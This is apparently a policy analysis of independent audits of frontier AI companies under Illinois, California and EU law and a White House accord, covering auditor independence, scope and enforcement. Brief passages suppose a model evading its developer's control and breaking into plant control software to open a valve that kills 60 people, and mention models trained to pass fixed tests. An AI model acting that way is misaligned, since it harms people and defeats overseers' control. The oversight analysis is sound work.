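Many evaluators doubt that anybody can yet draw firm conclusions about a whole company. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. Brundage and colleagues would reply, correctly, that a precise test of one part can give false confidence about the rest. But they accept that the field still needs a standard way to combine this evidence into one judgement about a company.

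Another criticism concerns auditors' independence. Miranda Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, co-wrote a paper that warns of two risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Auditors could be captured and come to serve the companies they examine, and rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from competitors. OpenAI's support for a bill in Congress that would place evaluators inside frontier developers makes both concerns more pressing.

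Brundage and colleagues treat the capture of auditors by their clients as a serious risk. They cite Enron to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients, and Brundage wants an independent body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees accountants in the United States. But the strict rule on payment begins only at AAL-3, which no company has reached. Audit requirements could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. The proposal exempts firms that only build on others' models, but a small developer within a year of the frontier would still have to pay for an AAL-1 audit.

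AVERI has some ties to the industry. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says no donor provides most of its money. He also discloses that several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models.

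The same paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. Brundage and colleagues' list is broader, since it includes fraud, privacy and emotional dependence. But their scheme focuses on large-scale harm, so an auditor could follow it closely and never look at how one employer's tool treats older applicants.

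Bogen also argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. Brundage and colleagues largely agree, because auditors provide evidence but don't set standards or punish companies that break them. They hope that insurers will offer better terms to audited companies and that large customers will demand audits. Developers that need neither the insurance nor those customers could still avoid audits, which is one reason some lawmakers have made them compulsory.

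## Laws on frontier AI audits in Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. California regulates the auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. The EU relies on outside testing under a voluntary code, and its regulator can also test models itself. The US federal government has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

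### The companies that Illinois covers

The Illinois Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later training as well as the original run. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine the model would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Audits are required only of "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally capable model but little revenue would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

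The electricity supplier and the firm that built its chatbot are not frontier developers, because neither trained a model. It is less clear whether a large bank that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is one, because the Illinois Act also counts the computing power used to fine-tune "a preceding foundation model". The bank is probably not covered, since it supplies only a tiny share of the total computing power, but the Act has no equivalent of the European Commission's one-third threshold to confirm this.

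### What the yearly audit checks

The audit covers Section 10 of the Illinois Act, which requires a large developer to:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from its own use of its models
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model that gives its intended uses and summarises the risk assessments
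- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The Act's text limits the audit to this one section, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act. An auditor would come across incident reporting only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents.

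The developer writes much of the standard for its own audit. For example, its framework might bar the release of any model that scores above 60 on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons, unless certain filters are active. The auditor can check the model's score and whether the filters are active. But the Illinois Act sets no maximum score, so the auditor could not find the company in breach just because a limit of 40 would have been safer.

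The rule on misleading statements gives the auditor more scope. If a company publicly calls a risk low, the auditor may have to consider whether the company's internal evidence supports that claim, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

Auditors may have little to examine in the first audits, because the Illinois Act's duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as its audit requirement. Many developers, however, will already have frameworks to comply with California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The Illinois Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for completing the audit.

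### Access, independence and the report

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Illinois Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The Illinois Act does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that testing a model is necessary to check a claim about it, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents. If the developer's reading prevails, the auditor will see how the company says it tested its models but will not be able to repeat the tests. Even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would normally include queries to the model.

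Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but those for frontier AI are still at an early stage.

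The law requires an audit in the strict sense, with a report signed by the auditor that states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

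Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois Act does not give the auditor the right to dispute redactions publicly, a right METR has at Anthropic.

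State officials may not see much more than the public does. They receive the redacted copy, and any report they request is also subject to redactions. A separate provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain one in some cases.

In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the audit rules, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework, so an auditor's report of a breach could lead to a lawsuit, but for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.01 per cent of revenue.

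### Harms outside the audit

Section 10 is about catastrophic risk, which the Illinois Act defines narrowly. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
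- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men meets none of these conditions, nor does a chatbot that misstates a customer's payment terms. Even deadly errors can fall outside the definition. If hospital software built on a frontier model killed 60 patients in different cities by giving them wrong doses, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident, and giving a wrong dose by mistake is not on the list of conduct.

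The auditor would check that the developer had published the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, which could help a company choose a model for a product. But the auditor would not have to check whether the model was reliable in those uses.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it.

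The exclusion doesn't exempt every harm that happens inside another company's product. For example, a valve might open and kill 60 people at a chemical plant that uses a frontier model alongside its control software. The exclusion applies if the control software was faulty and the model was only writing shift reports. It doesn't apply if the model broke into the control software without anyone's oversight and opened the valve, because the model caused the deaths.

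The definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion mainly confirms that a developer isn't responsible merely because its model was part of a system that failed. Cases between these two are harder, such as one where the plant's software supplier gave the model far more control than it needed and the model misused that control. The Illinois Act doesn't define "materially", and the developer's records might not show what the supplier did. Neumann and Singh's argument about failures that build up across several components also applies.

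### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate who may audit AI. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, neither law requires a developer or deployer to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will ban anyone in California from selling or conducting a "covered" audit without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. This definition includes applications as well as models, so it could apply to an audit of a hiring tool. It probably doesn't cover an evaluation that a company commissions for other reasons, such as METR's work at Anthropic. It probably doesn't cover an audit under Illinois law either, if "state law" means California's.

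California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot accept a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It cannot evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation.

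SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Once approved, they must report regularly on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That may encourage companies to get audited, although the phrase's meaning is unclear, according to the summary on Mondaq.

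On 18 September Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines in Executive Order N-9-26. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The summary on Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also used the order to request expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on topics including placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, having them check the companies' safety frameworks, and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

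Unlike Illinois, California does not require audits, but it will have a register of auditors, which Illinois lacks. If California adopted the proposal to have its verification organisations check companies' frameworks, its system would be much closer to that of Illinois.

### External evaluators and the AI Office in the EU

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, in addition to providing the Article 53 documentation required for every general-purpose model.

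The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. These could include bias throughout a widely used model, which the Illinois definition leaves out. Following the Code does not replace testing a particular employer's hiring tool.

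Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

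The second exception is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it could also benefit a developer that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for further research, including to the version with the fewest safety measures. That would help evaluators separate the model's behaviour from the effect of its filters, which was difficult in the British test of Mythos 5.

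The Code is voluntary, but under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

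These powers address two weaknesses in the American arrangements, since the AI Office doesn't need an invitation and can insist on testing the model. But the office doesn't have to test every year, so a model might go years without an official evaluation, while Illinois will require an annual audit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SpaceX now appears on the list of participants in place of xAI. The accord describes four layers of control:

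1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

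The third layer is an assessment of the company's controls, so in principle it is closer to the Illinois audit than to a test of one model. But the accord does not set auditor qualifications, independence rules or methods, or require publication of the results, according to another article on Mondaq. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalties. Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

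The accord was a change of direction for the administration, whose officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the audits. This was partly because many of the groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

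On 3 December the companies agreed on the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

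The White House described the December task as hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Monitoring models is different from judging whether the company's own monitoring works. If companies take the newer wording literally, the auditor could become part of the system it is supposed to check.

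Anthropic and OpenAI had already named outside evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and says their work supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The accord is unlikely to exempt a company from the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime has equivalent incident-reporting rules and requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws on frontier AI have no such condition about audits.

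The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Illinois Act | California's two laws | EU Code and AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside assessment compulsory? | Yes, yearly for large developers | No | For signatories of the Code, with exceptions; the AI Office can also order its own | No, but six companies have promised one |
| What does the assessor examine? | Compliance with Section 10 | Controls needed to comply with state law | The model's systemic risks | Whether the company's controls work |
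| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The client | The developer, or the AI Office for its own evaluations | The developer |
| What must the public be able to see? | A summary and a redacted report | The register of auditors | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk | Nothing |

### Who pays and who chooses

In most of these arrangements the developer chooses its assessor and often pays it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because a company that dislikes one year's report can hire a different assessor for the next.

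Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, compares AI evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds' safety and could switch to an agency that offered a better rating. A strict agency could lose customers, while investors bore the losses if a rating was too generous. Similarly, the AI company is the evaluator's client, and the public bears much of the risk.

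Auditors can depend on developers for more than payment. METR, which relies on other funders, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs developers to give it access.

Under its agreements with assessors, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of their teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones has an interest in the matter because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but its criticism is about specific terms. An assessor who can speak only to selected staff is less likely to hear from an employee who thinks a safeguard has failed.

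The four assessors are not all doing the same kind of work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models during training, and ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work. That makes Goodfire more like a consultant than an independent auditor, though it will also publish findings. If it later audited a model it had helped to debug, it would be judging its own work, which California's law would forbid in a covered audit.

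Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also says an evaluator should have expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio doesn't meet the last condition, because SecureBio still needs approval to publish its findings.

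### Pooled funds, disclosure and several evaluators

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Illinois plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so a state could collect money for audits in much the same way. But a fund would solve only part of the problem if each company still chose its evaluator. The body running the fund would also need to assign evaluators, and the law would need to require companies to admit them.

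A second remedy is disclosure. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not make a dependent evaluator independent. It also does not help when companies never publish an evaluation, as happened with some New York hiring audits.

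The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's safety staff. If two groups examined the same claim, a lenient one would risk being contradicted, and a company would gain less from finding a friendly evaluator. OpenAI has four assessors, but they work under different terms and mostly answer different questions, so they have little chance to check one another. But giving every group full access would cost more and increase the risk of leaks.

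### The risk of minimal compliance

Compulsory audits may free auditors from depending on invitations from companies, but they create another problem. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need to change how a company works. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view. She worries that companies will test their models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

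New York's hiring law gives some support to both O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan. Few employers published audits, as O'Shaughnessy would expect, but weak enforcement makes the law a poor test of the strong requirements Bauer-Kahan has in mind.

The Illinois Act could encourage minimal compliance by giving developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so each precise commitment adds a possible violation that an auditor could find and the attorney general could sue over. A company that commits to "appropriate testing" takes less legal risk than one that commits to ten named tests before every release. Developers must publish and justify material changes, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly but does not stop a company from starting with a vague one.

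Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring some minimum content, such as tests that every large developer must run. Fixed tests could go out of date quickly, and developers might train their models to pass them. Training for the tests would be harder if a regulator could revise the list each year and auditors could add their own tests, but the Illinois Act provides for neither.
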